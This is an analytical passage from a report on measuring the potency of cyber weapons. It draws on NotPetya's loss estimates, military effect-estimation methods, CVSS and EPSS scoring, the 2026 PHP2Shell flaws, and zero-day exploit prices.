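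Johansmeyer considers it the most credible of five estimates, but the other four do little to confirm it. *Systemic Cyber Risk and Aggregate Impacts* (Welburn and Strong, 2021) gives two of them, $3 billion and $57 billion, as the ends of a modeled range, and Johansmeyer sets both aside as outliers. The lowest of the remaining three, $8 billion, is a figure Johansmeyer himself had mentioned off the cuff at an insurance workshop.

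He has also tried adding up the known losses. His total in the Irregular Warfare Initiative article comes to $4.9 billion, about half the official figure:

- $1.7 billion for Merck, from insurance data
- $1.3 billion for Saint-Gobain, Mondelez, Reckitt Benckiser, Nuance and others
- $1 billion for FedEx
- $300 million for Maersk
- up to $560 million for Ukraine

Several of these numbers are uncertain. FedEx first disclosed a loss of $300 million, but the insurance data company Verisk later put it at about $1 billion. The figure for Ukraine, 0.5 per cent of GDP, comes from the country's finance minister, who offered it as his "boldest assumption". Johansmeyer, in *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks*, could not trace it to any published method.

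The sum also leaves out the customers' losses of $7.3 billion. Including them would bring the total to about $12 billion, although some of their lost sales probably went to competitors, which reduces the worldwide loss. So $10 billion may be roughly right if it includes knock-on losses, and about double the documented amount if it does not. Years after the attack, the damage is still uncertain by at least a factor of two, even with company accounts and insurance claims that an estimate made beforehand from the code could not have used.

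### Why an average misleads

A worm's average effect over many possible releases is a poor rating because it can be far from the effect of every individual release. Suppose that out of 100 releases, 99 infect ten machines each and one infects a million. The average is about 10,000 machines, which is a thousand times the usual result and a hundredth of the worst.

Losses from cyberattacks seem to be heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme cases make up much of the total. The 24 catastrophes since 1998 in Johansmeyer's dataset have a median cost of about $5 billion in 2025 dollars and a mean of about $15 billion. Two worms, SoBig in 2003 and MyDoom in 2004, account for 41 per cent of the total. NotPetya, at $13 billion in 2025 dollars, cost more than 14 of the other 23 but less than the mean, and Johansmeyer calls it a below-average catastrophe.

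The data are poor. The estimates for SoBig and MyDoom rely on mi2g, a consultancy that critics accused of exaggerating cyber risks. Halving both estimates would still leave the mean more than twice the median. The dataset also excludes anything that cost less than $800 million, so it leaves out every worm that did little damage. Including those worms would lower the median much more than the mean.

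The spread model suggests why the distribution of damage has a heavy tail. Damage is roughly the number of infected machines multiplied by the loss per machine, and the number of infected machines grows exponentially once each one infects more than one other on average (R > 1). A worm that reaches an unpatched, well-connected network whose owner has many dependent customers does far more damage than it would if only one of those conditions held.

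Johansmeyer finds the same data more reassuring, because cyber catastrophes have become rarer and smaller since 2004 and none has come close to the worst natural disasters. That is a fair description of the past, but 24 events, most of them poorly measured, cannot show how bad the next one could be. The American Academy of Actuaries, which has modelled the cost of several cyber scenarios, warns that loss estimates can vary tenfold depending on assumptions about disruption and recovery.

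### Could the authors have limited the spread?

Perhaps NotPetya was unpredictable only because its developers were reckless. Stuxnet's developers had shown that a program can check where it is running before it acts. An article in The Cipher Brief argues that the Kremlin expected NotPetya to affect only Ukrainian businesses and government agencies, but that the code contained nothing to confine it there. According to the article, keeping an automated attack to its intended target takes "incredible planning and exquisite intelligence".

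The attackers could have gathered that intelligence, because M.E.Doc's updates already let them collect information from its customers' systems before the attack. They could have excluded multinationals or made the program check a computer's language and time zone. Instead they seem to have relied on M.E.Doc to select Ukrainian victims, which failed because the Ukrainian offices of foreign companies shared networks with their headquarters. NotPetya also spread to Russia, where it infected the oil company Rosneft and the steelmaker Evraz. Either the attackers misjudged the spread or they did not care. The host of Darknet Diaries had heard that the hackers told Maersk they had not expected it to spread so far, but this is hearsay.

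The objection is a good reason to blame the authors, and a military that estimates collateral damage before it attacks might well have rejected the plan. But it is a weaker argument for rating the code. Restricting the malware to Ukraine would have prevented the largest losses, but the damage there would still have depended on patches, shared passwords and what people needed the computers for. Anyone who obtained a copy could also delete the restriction, so a rating of the restricted version would describe its authors' intentions more than the damage the weapon could do.

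### Who should have paid

Insurers earn their living by estimating losses in advance, and most had not priced this one. The insured losses came to just under $3.3 billion, according to the insurance news site Artemis, and about 90 per cent of that fell under "silent" cover, meaning policies that did not explicitly address cyberattacks. Dedicated cyber insurance paid for only about 3 per cent of the total damage, as Bateman (2020) notes in *Does Your Cyber Insurance Cover a State-Sponsored Attack?*

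Merck had "all risks" property insurance that covered up to $1.75 billion in losses above a $150 million deductible. Its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded damage from "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents. The insurers' consultant had concluded that people working for Russia were very likely behind NotPetya, and the insurers argued that "hostile" covered any government action that showed ill will.

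In May 2023, the New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division ruled against the eight insurers that had not yet settled with Merck, with almost $700 million at stake. New Jersey courts read exclusions narrowly, and the judges held that the war exclusion required military action. It therefore did not apply to an attack on an accounting software supplier and its civilian customers, regardless of who ordered it. The judges declined to say which cyberattacks the exclusion might cover. Merck and the insurers settled in January 2024 on undisclosed terms, according to Elgan (2024).

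The judges also quoted an earlier New Jersey decision, according to which war exclusions exist to free insurers from liability where it is "impossible to evaluate the risks". K&L Gates' *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders* (2023) describes how insurers were already proposing changes to their war exclusions by the time of the ruling.

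## How do armed forces estimate a cyber operation's effects?

Insurers learned what NotPetya had cost from the claims, but a commander needs to estimate before approving an attack how likely it is to work and how much harm it may do to others. The US armed forces have made these estimates for bombs and missiles since the 1960s, and have tried to make them for cyber operations since 2003. Both kinds of estimate combine facts about the weapon and the target, but in very different proportions.

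### The calculation for a bomb

Planners call matching weapons to targets "weaponeering". In the early 1960s, a board of US Army and Air Force staff found "large gaps" and "gross inaccuracies" in the data on bombs, according to a history by Mark Gallagher and Michael Horta in the Modeling and Simulation Coordination Office's *Cyber Warfare is no Computer Game* (2013). The Joint Chiefs of Staff responded in 1964 by ordering what became the Joint Munitions Effectiveness Manuals. The manuals are now software, with data on what damage a weapon can do, how accurately it can be delivered, and how much each type of target can withstand, according to the fiscal year 2025 report *Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness (JTCG/ME) Program* by DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons testing office.

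A simple calculation for one weapon needs only two numbers. The lethal radius (LR) is the distance within which the explosion destroys the target. The circular error probable (CEP) is the median miss distance, so half of all shots land closer to the aim point than this. St. Ledger (2017), in *Nuclear Targeting Terms for Engineers and Scientists*, assumes that the misses follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation σ in both directions. The chance of landing within a distance R of the aim point is then 1 − e^(−R²/2σ²). By definition this chance is one half when R equals the CEP, which fixes σ. Setting R to the lethal radius gives the probability of a kill with a single shot:

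P = 1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²)

With a lethal radius of 300 metres and a CEP of 200 metres, the ratio is 1.5, its square is 2.25, and P is about 0.79.

The CEP describes the weapon and its delivery. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* explains that the US military estimates it for nuclear missiles from operational tests. The lethal radius also depends on the target. Blast pressure falls roughly with the cube of distance, so the lethal radius is about half as large against a target that can withstand eight times the pressure. In the example, P would drop from 0.79 to 0.32. The attacker could bring it back to 0.79 with eight times the yield or half the CEP.

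Outsiders can make such estimates too. In *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos*, Snyder (2024) worked out how close a conventional weapon would have to explode to disable a missile in a US, Russian or Chinese silo, and then calculated single-shot kill probabilities.

Nuclear war planners multiply the kill probability by the chances that the weapon survives an enemy attack before launch, gets past the defences and functions properly. They call the product damage expectancy.

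### A chain of probabilities for a cyber operation

Cyber planners borrowed this idea. Gallagher and Horta describe effect expectancy, which is the probability of access multiplied by the probability of effect. Gaining access is typically the harder part. Planners of conventional air strikes, by contrast, could mostly leave reaching the target out of the calculation.

Suppose a planner wants to disable an air-defence computer for the two hours of a raid. The two probabilities can be divided further into four, each of which assumes that the earlier conditions hold:

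P = P(access holds) × P(configuration unchanged) × P(payload works) × P(effect lasts)

| Condition | Illustrative chance | What it mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Access holds | 0.8 | Whether the defenders change a password or find the intruder |
| Configuration unchanged | 0.7 | When the defenders update or replace their equipment |
| Payload works | 0.9 | The attackers' code, and how well their test system matched the target |
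| Effect lasts | 0.6 | How quickly the defenders notice the failure and restart the computer |

The product is about 0.30. If the attackers learn that the defenders are planning a software update before the raid, they might lower their estimate of the chance of an unchanged configuration to 0.1. The product then falls to about 0.04, even though their code is the same. Only one of the four inputs describes the tool, and even that one depends on knowing the target well enough to build a realistic copy for testing.

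*Systemic Methodology for Cyber Offense and Defense* (Pinto and Zurasky, 2020) gives a more detailed version with the same imbalance. Seven of its eight factors concern the target or the attacker's knowledge of it, including how current the intelligence is, how complete the network map is, and whether the target's IT staff will notice the attack. The eighth is the chance that the payload achieves the desired effect.

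They apply this to an imaginary chemical weapons plant whose software has a zero-day flaw. At first the plant has a single network, a weak firewall and two IT staff with outdated scanning tools. After the flaw becomes public, the plant divides its network, restricts access and hires more staff. The score, which is the eighth root of the product of the factors, falls from about 0.09 to 0.03. Even the payload factor falls from "high" to "low", because defenders can now recognise the code.

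Pinto and Zurasky assign 0.1 to anything an expert judges "high", 0.05 to "moderate" and 0.01 to "low", and take the eighth root of the product to make very small numbers easier to read. The product itself falls by a factor of 10,000. A planner can use the scores to compare two options against the same plant, but a commander cannot use them to estimate how often the attack would succeed, because they are not probabilities in the way that 0.79 is.

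Repeating the attack also helps less than it does with bombs. If one bomb has an even chance of destroying a target and each result is independent, two bombs have a 75 per cent chance and three have 87.5 per cent. The air-defence attackers could try again if a connection dropped or the payload crashed. But if an update has closed the flaw, every attempt with that tool fails. However many times they try, their overall chance can't exceed 0.7, or 0.1 once they expect the update. To do better, they need a tool that uses a different flaw.

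### Manuals for cyber weapons

In 2003, US Strategic Command ran an experiment with offensive cyber operations and set up a group to predict the results. The group copied the structure of the munitions manuals, with separate teams for target vulnerability, weapon capabilities and methods. By 2011 it had produced six approved planning tools for information operations, two of which applied to cyberattacks. One guided an analyst through each stage of an operation, and the other needed less information but gave a rougher estimate.

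Gallagher, who founded the group, and Horta concede that the data were hard to get. A weapon's effect can depend on details as small as which options a program's owner has switched on. Test results are also highly classified, so the two proposed that testers give planners only aggregate figures for the effect, without revealing how the weapon achieves it.

Some critics thought cyber operations moved too fast for any manual. Gallagher and Horta replied that firefights do too, but effectiveness data still help decide which rifles soldiers carry. They also warned that commanders without an estimate of a cyberattack's effects would bomb the target instead.

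The group that produces the munitions manuals had taken on cyber operations years before *Differentiating Kinetic and Cyber Weapons to Improve Integrated Combat* (Dykstra, Inglis and Walcott, 2020) was published. The paper therefore went too far in saying that cyber weapons had no counterpart to that group, but it was right that experience with cyber weapons was far less mature than experience with kinetic weapons.

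The current tool is Cyber Operations Lethality and Effectiveness (COLE), and the Pentagon released version 4.1 in the 2025 fiscal year. Planners use it to model the target's network, and it then generates possible attack paths automatically. According to *COLE Cyberspace Operations Lethality and Effectiveness*, a flyer from its developer, ARA, the tool calculates the probability that a sequence of attacks will produce an effect, and it requires knowledge of the target's vulnerabilities. COLE therefore gives a number for a weapon only against a particular network in a particular state.

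### Test ranges and bystanders

The munitions manuals rely on test explosions. The cyber equivalent is testing on a cyber range, which is now also used to measure AI agents. An attacker can test against a copy of the target, as Stuxnet's developers apparently did with real centrifuges, but the copy has to be accurate and up to date.

In the same 2013 journal issue, Ryan Norman of the Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center and Christopher Davis of Sandia National Laboratories complained that the military's ranges were expensive to set up and hard to reuse. The networks and threats in them were often unrealistic, and testers sometimes had to assume an effect instead of producing it. Tests often left out layers of defence that a real network would have, so they could make a weapon look better or worse than it was.

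However good a test is, its results go out of date. In a 2019 interview quoted in C4ISRNET's *Pentagon's weapon tester pushes for better assessments of offensive cyber tools*, General Paul Nakasone, then head of US Cyber Command, said that a guided bomb might be good for five, ten or 15 years, whereas his command's capabilities "rarely last six months".

Armed forces also estimate harm to bystanders. For bombs, the Pentagon detonates munitions under buildings and in the ground, measures the debris and blast, and uses the results to predict the danger to people and structures nearby. Distance from the target is a poor guide to what else a cyberattack will harm. In *Cyber Weapons and Precision-Guided Munitions*, James Acton cites a 2008 US attack on a terrorist website in Saudi Arabia that reportedly disrupted more than 300 other servers because the attackers did not understand the system well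 enough.

### How an attacker finds out what happened

To judge whether an attack worked, armed forces carry out a battle damage assessment, which estimates the physical damage, the loss of function, and the effect on the larger system the target belongs to. This can be difficult even with bombs. In the 1991 Gulf War, a successful strike on a hardened building often left nothing visible from above except the bomb's entry hole, so analysts seriously underestimated the damage.

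Attackers who are still inside a network can watch the target from there or have the weapon report its results. Sometimes they can also check from outside. Israel reportedly used a cyberattack to help disable Syrian air defences before it bombed a reactor in 2007, and Acton suggests it could have checked that they were down by monitoring the radars' emissions.

On balance, though, Acton expects precise cyberattacks to be harder to assess. An attacker who wants to stop a missile from launching may not know whether the attack has worked until the enemy tries to launch it. Many effects are temporary, so the attacker must check more than once. A victim who discovers the attack may shut the attacker out, or leave the connection open and send false information through it.

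Some rough numbers show how much this deception could matter. Suppose an attack has a 0.30 chance of working, and the attacker's monitoring reports success in 90 per cent of the cases where it did work. If the monitoring also reports success after 5 per cent of failures, then a report of success is correct with probability

(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.05) ≈ 0.89

If the victim fakes signs of damage and raises the rate of false reports to 40 per cent, the probability drops to 0.49, so the attacker has about even odds when deciding whether to send in the aircraft.

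The victim can also mislead an attacker by accident. If engineers blame faulty parts for damage caused by sabotage, as the staff at Natanz could easily have done, an attacker who reads their messages learns that machines are failing but not what is causing the failures.

Poor feedback also makes the next estimate worse. The Pentagon checks its weaponeering software against reports and video from air strikes, and US forces used about 3,600 weapons in just three recent operations. *Cyber effects analysis and characterization* (2024), by researchers at Canada's Department of National Defence, lists a lack of quantitative observations and direct feedback among the reasons cyber metrics lag behind those for physical weapons.

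### Operation Glowing Symphony

In November 2016, US Cyber Command began an operation to disrupt the media and propaganda of the Islamic State, the armed group that then held parts of Iraq and Syria. Cyber Command called it the most complex offensive cyber operation it had yet conducted. The National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, later obtained the assessments of the operation, with many passages blacked out.

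The assessors used measures of performance, which show whether a force carried out its tasks, and measures of effectiveness, which show whether the enemy's behaviour or capabilities changed. For example, a team that deletes every file on its list has performed perfectly, but it has achieved little if the enemy kept copies.

In a briefing dated 14 November, U.S. Cyber Command (2016) rated its performance green, for successful, with one indicator at amber. The briefer left out effectiveness because the command was still collecting data. About a month into the operation, U.S. Cyber Command's *USCYBERCOM 30-Day Assessment of Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* again rated performance green, with two indicators at amber. It concluded that the operation had made the Islamic State lose time and resources and had disrupted its media. But it described some effects as temporary and the full impact as "difficult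 to assess comprehensively". It recommended setting measurable criteria for effectiveness in future, based on what intelligence the command could expect to have about the enemy.

This operation's damage was relatively easy to assess because propaganda has to be public to be useful, and US intelligence agencies had prepared to look for the effects. Martelle (2018), in *Joint Task Force ARES and Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY*, also points to some independent evidence, a study by Audrey Alexander of English-language extremist activity on Twitter. Activity had been falling since February 2016, with repeated recoveries, until it dropped sharply in November and did not recover.

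The timing fits, but the decline had started months before the operation. Cyber Command also timed the operation to coincide with the offensive to retake Mosul, the group's largest city in Iraq, and a group that is losing a city may well post less, whatever happens to its computers. A later assessment reported a "significant reduction" in the online campaign, according to Al Arabiya's *US military declassified documents claim 'success' in hacking ISIS* (2020). Nobody can say how much of that reduction the hackers caused without knowing what the group would have posted otherwise.

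The documents also show that other government agencies objected to the plan even though Cyber Command estimated that it would cause no collateral damage. The dispute went up to cabinet-level meetings, which led to changes in the plan. The reasons are blacked out, but press reports at the time said officials were worried about attacking material stored on computers in other countries, including allies.

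### Does every weapon depend on its target?

A sceptic could reply that none of this is unique to cyber weapons. A bomb that wrecks a house may barely damage a bunker, and it has no effect on a target that has moved.

Acton's comparison with precision-guided munitions supports this objection. Guided bombs and cruise missiles almost always hit the point they are aimed at, but the intended target may not be there. In 1999, US bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, where they were aimed, because planners had misidentified the building. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft flew about 1,460 sorties against Iraq's Scud missiles and related targets without a confirmed kill of a mobile launcher. Acton likens a computer system to such a launcher, because an attacker who has found one cannot know how long the opportunity to strike will last.

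Much of the difference is therefore one of degree. Both kinds of attack need intelligence, though a cyberattack usually needs more detail. That intelligence goes out of date in both cases, and a Scud launcher may drive away sooner than an administrator installs an update. Enemies also learn to counter both kinds of weapon. However, Acton notes that a new air-defence system typically takes years to develop, while a victim can often fix a software flaw so quickly that the weapon works only once.

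A nuclear attacker can compensate for a difficult target with better warheads or more of them. A larger or more accurate warhead improves the odds of destroying a bunker, and the formula gives the size of the improvement. If a launcher has moved, an attacker with enough warheads can cover the whole area where it might be. A higher-yield weapon is at least as destructive as an equally accurate smaller one against all of these targets. Cyber tools, other than flooding attacks, differ in kind. An exploit for a flaw that the target does not have fails however many times it is used, and a tool that fails on one network may be the only one that works on the next, so no measure of strength can rank these tools in a single order.

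An attacker who can find new flaws could get around part of this problem. Some weapons search for mobile targets on their own. Israel's Harpy drone, for example, circles until it detects an enemy radar, then attacks it. In 2017, Acton imagined a cyber weapon that would find and exploit vulnerabilities in the same way, but did not feel qualified to say whether anyone could build one. AI agents can now do some of this work, and more searching can improve their odds against a target that has changed.

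Military planners can use estimates that depend on the target because they are deciding about one network on one date. To rate the same tool realistically, negotiators would need each side to describe its own networks in detail, which would give the other side much of the intelligence needed to attack them.

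## Do severity scores and exploit prices measure potency?

Military planners include the target in their calculations, but companies that defend networks have long used a rating that leaves it out. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives each publicly known vulnerability a score from 0 to 10, which anyone with a good description of the flaw can calculate. Exploits also have a market price, which is what a buyer will pay for them. Neither number requires studying a particular network, so either might serve as a rough equivalent of nuclear yield.

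### How the severity score works

To rate how hard the flaw is to exploit, an assessor records whether the attacker can reach it over a network, whether the attack needs special conditions, whether the attacker needs an account, and whether a user has to do something, such as open a file. The assessor also rates how far the attacker can read data, change data and interrupt service. Each answer has a fixed weight, and a formula turns the weights into a "base score".

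Inventive HQ's *CVSS v3.1 Calculator* takes as its example a flaw that an attacker can exploit over the internet, with no login and no action by a user, to gain full control of data and service. Each of the three "high" impact answers has a weight of 0.56, so the calculation runs:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)³] = 5.87

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

Base score = 5.87 + 3.89 = 9.76, which the system rounds up to 9.8

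A CVSS score of 9.0 or higher counts as critical. *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database, gives a separate formula for flaws that let an attacker reach beyond the vulnerable component. This formula multiplies the sum of the impact and exploitability subscores by 1.08 and caps the result at 10.

The committee behind the system sorted real vulnerabilities into severity levels, then adjusted the formula until its results matched. The constants 6.42 and 8.22 come from that adjustment, not from measurements of damage, so the scores can at best rank flaws in order of severity. Unlike yields in megatons, they can't be compared as ratios, so a flaw that scores 9.8 is not twice as bad as one that scores 4.9.

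The formula also has no term for what the flawed machine does. A "high" effect on availability means the attacker can stop the machine, whether it displays a school's lunch menu or runs a hospital scanner. The formula doesn't count how many machines have the flaw, either. In its *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document*, FIRST, the non-profit organisation that owns the system, describes the base characteristics as constant over time and assumes a reasonable worst case across the places where people use the software.

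Organisations can put some of this back with environmental metrics, which FIRST defines as characteristics unique to one user's environment. An organisation states how much it needs the machine's data and service, and corrects the base answers to fit its own network. For the 9.8 flaw, the version 3.1 formula gives these results:

| The organisation's assessment | Adjusted score |
|---|---|
| The machine is vital | 9.8 |
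| The machine is of average importance | 9.8 |
| An attacker can reach it only from a neighbouring network | 8.8 |
| The machine is unimportant | 8.0 |
| Other defences stop the attack from having any effect | 0 |

A vital machine scores no higher than an average one because the formula caps the impact term, and this flaw already reaches the cap on an average machine. The score rises by only 1.8 points from an unimportant machine to a vital one, while NotPetya cost Merck more than 40 times as much as it cost WPP.

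Most organisations skip even this adjustment. Rapid7 (2023) notes that in practice people had used only the base metrics. It adds that only the organisation running the system can supply the threat and environmental values, and that this takes time and staff. The NVD does not provide those values.

Version 4.0, which FIRST released in November 2023, is better at describing damage that spreads. It has separate metrics for harm to the vulnerable system and harm to "subsequent" systems that an attacker can damage through it, as Sophos explains. It drops the scope metric and renames the time-dependent metrics "threat" metrics, according to SC Media. It also replaces the formula with a lookup table built from expert rankings. The flaw that scored 9.8 now scores 9.3 if it harms only the vulnerable system and 10.0 if it also gives full control of subsequent systems.

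But the base score does not depend on what those systems do. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* version 4.0 specification sets any missing threat or environmental value to the most severe one. Supplemental metrics can record, for example, whether an attack could injure people, but they do not change the score. For that danger to affect the score, an organisation has to enter it as an environmental metric.

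### Does severity predict exploitation?

A severe flaw does no damage if nobody exploits it, so researchers have compared severity scores with the flaws attackers exploit. Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci (2014), in *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies*, found that fixing a flaw only because it had a high CVSS score was equivalent to picking flaws to fix at random. They found a much better guide in whether criminals were trading an exploit for the flaw.

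FIRST now runs a second system for this purpose, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which 0dayNews' *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Tracker* describes as a modelled probability of exploitation within 30 days. The model learns from past attacks and from signs such as published exploit code. FIRST compared the two systems on 139,473 vulnerabilities in October 2023. Over the next 30 days, sensors recorded exploitation activity against 3,852 of them.

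| Rule for choosing flaws to fix | Flaws chosen | Of those, attacked | Share of chosen flaws attacked | Share of attacked flaws caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or more | 80,024 | 3,166 | 4% | 82% |
| EPSS probability of 10% or more | 3,735 | 2,435 | 65% | 63% |

Severity scores did somewhat better here than Allodi and Massacci's result would suggest. Of the high-scoring flaws, 4 per cent were attacked, compared with 2.8 per cent expected from a random choice. That is still a weak signal, and a defender who followed it would have had to fix more than half of all known vulnerabilities.

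The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have already used. Federal agencies must install the fix for each listed flaw by a set date. In September 2026, CISA listed three flaws in Cisco, Citrix and Fortinet products and gave agencies until the 12th to fix them, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Flags Exploited Cisco, Citrix, Fortinet Flaws* (2026). A listing is stronger evidence than a forecast, but CISA can add a flaw only after the first attack, and a listing doesn't show whether the flaw was used against one victim or thousands.

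Some exploited flaws never reach the catalogue. To estimate how many, Peter Mell and Jonathan Spring proposed a measure called Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities in a 2025 paper for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It combines a flaw's past EPSS forecasts into the probability that somebody has exploited it by now. In simplified form, with p₁ to pₙ as the forecasts for successive 30-day periods:

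probability of past exploitation = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If a flaw has a forecast 2 per cent chance of being exploited in each of 12 periods, the chance that it has been exploited at least once is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22 per cent. Any errors in EPSS carry over into this result, and NIST asked companies for exploitation data to test the measure. Even a perfect version would give only the chance that an attack has happened, not its size.

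### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP, a programming language, powers some 70 per cent of websites, according to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026). In 2024 researchers found several bugs in it that seemed impossible to exploit, so nobody fixed them. In 2026 the security firm Calif built working exploits with some help from AI. The two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, let an attacker without a login run code on a web server.

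News of the PHP flaws leaked on 20 October, a day before the fix. That day, CERT-EU's *Critical Vulnerabilities in PHP* (2026), an advisory from the EU institutions' cybersecurity service, told organisations to prepare to patch immediately, and to consider isolating internet-facing applications if they could not. The only technical detail it gave to support this advice was a severity score of 9.2 for each flaw.

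OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) lists two scores for the PHP flaw, 9.2 from PHP's maintainers and 10.0 from the security firm watchTowr. A week later, a flaw in Contact Manager, an add-on for the website software WordPress, got 9.8, though OffSeq's *CVE-2026-109218* (2026) recorded no known exploitation of it. The add-on's score may come from an older version of CVSS, but no version measures how many websites run the software. The flaw behind EternalBlue, the exploit used in both WannaCry and NotPetya, has an official version 3 score below 9.

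Attackers responded to the PHP announcement within minutes. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the network company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts by the next day and that Japanese banks and airlines had taken services offline. But the vice-president of the BSI, Germany's cyber agency, had seen no attempt succeed and said he had expected attackers to move much faster.

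The target's configuration explains much of the delay. *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (PHP Foundation, 2026) had said that the flaws allowed an attack "under the right conditions". *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026) cited dozens of experts who thought most of the public exploits worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. *I want my Wednesday back*, by the developer Luitjes (2026), gives a plausible reason. The best public exploit he found had to match the server's exact software build and needed predictable conditions. A busy website spreads unpredictable traffic over many processes and often filters out suspicious requests. Some sites were never exposed. *Your WordPress.com Site Is Protected Against PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities* (Stewart, 2026) told customers of that hosting service that they did not need to do anything.

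Attackers had still not widely exploited the flaws by 26 October, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. One research group had logged more than 50,000 malicious requests from over 600 addresses. A researcher at Perplexity had recorded 35 successful break-ins, all on decoy servers that he had set up to favour the attacker. The security company Palo Alto Networks had withdrawn its claim that the flaws were linked to an attack on a European government agency.

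Later reports showed many exploitation attempts but did not reveal a mass attack. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) counted 209,276 attempts on its decoy sensors by 28 October and two successes, about one in 100,000, though some of those sensors may not have been vulnerable. A day later, its count of successes had risen to six. EPSS forecasts exploitation activity, which this case shows can be a poor measure of damage.

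A far more careful attacker had done better. The Israeli firm Dream found that a group it believes to be Chinese had written its own exploit for one vendor's firewalls, apparently with AI tools. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes how the group narrowed its targets:

| Stage | Firewalls |
|---|---|
| Found on the internet with an exposed management page | about 19,000 |
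| Answered a scan with their software version | about 5,000 |
| In the chosen countries and running a suitable version | 240 |
| Broken into | 25 |

Greig's *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (2026) gives the number of compromised firewalls as 24 rather than 25, and dates most of the attacks to 23 and 24 October. On 23 October, experts were still telling reporters that no attempt had succeeded, and news of these break-ins came out only several days later. On 22 of the firewalls, the attackers only left themselves a way back in. They concentrated on the other two, which seemed to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government, and took passwords, private keys and a map of its network.

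The PHP flaws gave the group only limited access to a firewall. To gain full control, the group added a Linux flaw that an attacker can use only after getting into a machine. The Linux flaw scored 7.8, lower than the 9.2 for the PHP part of the chain. An analyst can score such a chain as a unit, but the scale stops at 10, which leaves little room above 9.2 to reflect the added control.

Supporters of CVSS could fairly reply that it measures severity rather than likelihood, and that a warning that makes people patch will look exaggerated afterwards. Whittaker judged on 30 October that the patching effort had largely averted a wave of hacks, or at least that the wave had not come. Nobody can know how many servers would have been hacked without the patches. The head of the security firm Trail of Bits described an unreleased exploit that works on standard server configurations under normal load.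 If criminals had built it first, there might have been far more hacks in October, and the flaws would still have scored 9.2.

On 19 November, after the first patch, PHP's maintainers fixed seven more critical flaws, one of which came from an incomplete repair of PHP2Shell (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Four days later, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) described another way to carry out the same kind of attack. In December the industry was still arguing over whether it had overreacted, and *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) takes up that question.

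### What buyers pay for

Exploit prices cover secret flaws, which matter more to a military than the public ones that severity scores cover. Brokers buy zero-day exploits from researchers and resell them, mostly to governments, and some advertise what they will pay. TechCrunch has reported offers by Crowdfense and Advanced Security Solutions, both in the United Arab Emirates, and by Operation Zero in Russia. Apple also pays researchers to report flaws in its products so that it can fix them.

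| Buyer | Date of offer | Target | Highest offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdfense | April 2024 | iPhone | $7 million |
| Crowdfense | April 2024 | Android phone | $5 million |
| Crowdfense | April 2024 | WhatsApp or iMessage | $5 million |
| Crowdfense | April 2024 | Safari browser | $3.5 million |
| Crowdfense | April 2024 | Chrome browser | $3 million |
| Operation Zero | March 2025 | Telegram | $4 million |
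| Advanced Security Solutions | August 2025 | Any smartphone, by text message | $20 million |
| Apple | October 2025 | Its own devices | $2 million before bonuses |

These prices are advertised maximums, and a broker has reasons to advertise high, but the differences between them are still informative. Operation Zero offered up to $500,000 for a Telegram exploit that needed one click from the victim, and up to $1.5 million for one that needed none. Reliability and stealth raise the price and also make an exploit more useful, so to that extent price tracks potency.

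Scarcity also affects an exploit's price. Crowdfense's top offer for a phone exploit was $3 million in 2019. By 2024 it had more than doubled, largely because manufacturers had made phones harder to break into. In May 2020 the broker Zerodium temporarily stopped buying several kinds of iPhone exploit because researchers had sent it too many. A glut lowers an exploit's price without changing which phones the exploit can break into.

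Exploit prices also depend on demand, which makes them a worse measure of potency. In April 2021 the broker Zerodium temporarily tripled its offer for a WordPress exploit to $300,000, when WordPress ran about 40 per cent of websites. It had already offered up to $2.5 million for an Android exploit. Governments want to read the messages of particular people, so a phone exploit is worth millions to them even if they use it on a few dozen targets and break nothing. An exploit for a pump controller could do more physical harm, but it has few potential buyers.

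Price also depends on how long the exploit is likely to last, and brokers often pay in instalments that stop if the maker fixes the flaw. Suppose an exploit is worth b dollars a month to its owner, and each month there is a probability q that it stops working. Ignoring interest,

value ≈ b / q

Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 zero-day exploits in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) and found an average life of 6.9 years, or 83 months. That corresponds to a chance q of about 1.2 per cent that an exploit's life ends in any given month. If defenders using AI raised q to 5 per cent, the expected life would fall to 20 months and the exploit's value would fall by about three quarters, but its effect on a vulnerable machine would stay the same.

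AI could push exploit prices down as well as up. The PHP case suggests that exploits are getting easier to produce, since Calif turned supposedly harmless bugs into working attacks, and a researcher at another firm told CNBC that his team had built an exploit in less than a day. More supply should lower prices. But prices could rise if makers use the same tools to remove the easy flaws, because the remaining flaws will be scarcer and governments, whose exploits will expire sooner, will need to buy replacements more often. The published offers are too few, and most are too old, to show which effect is stronger.

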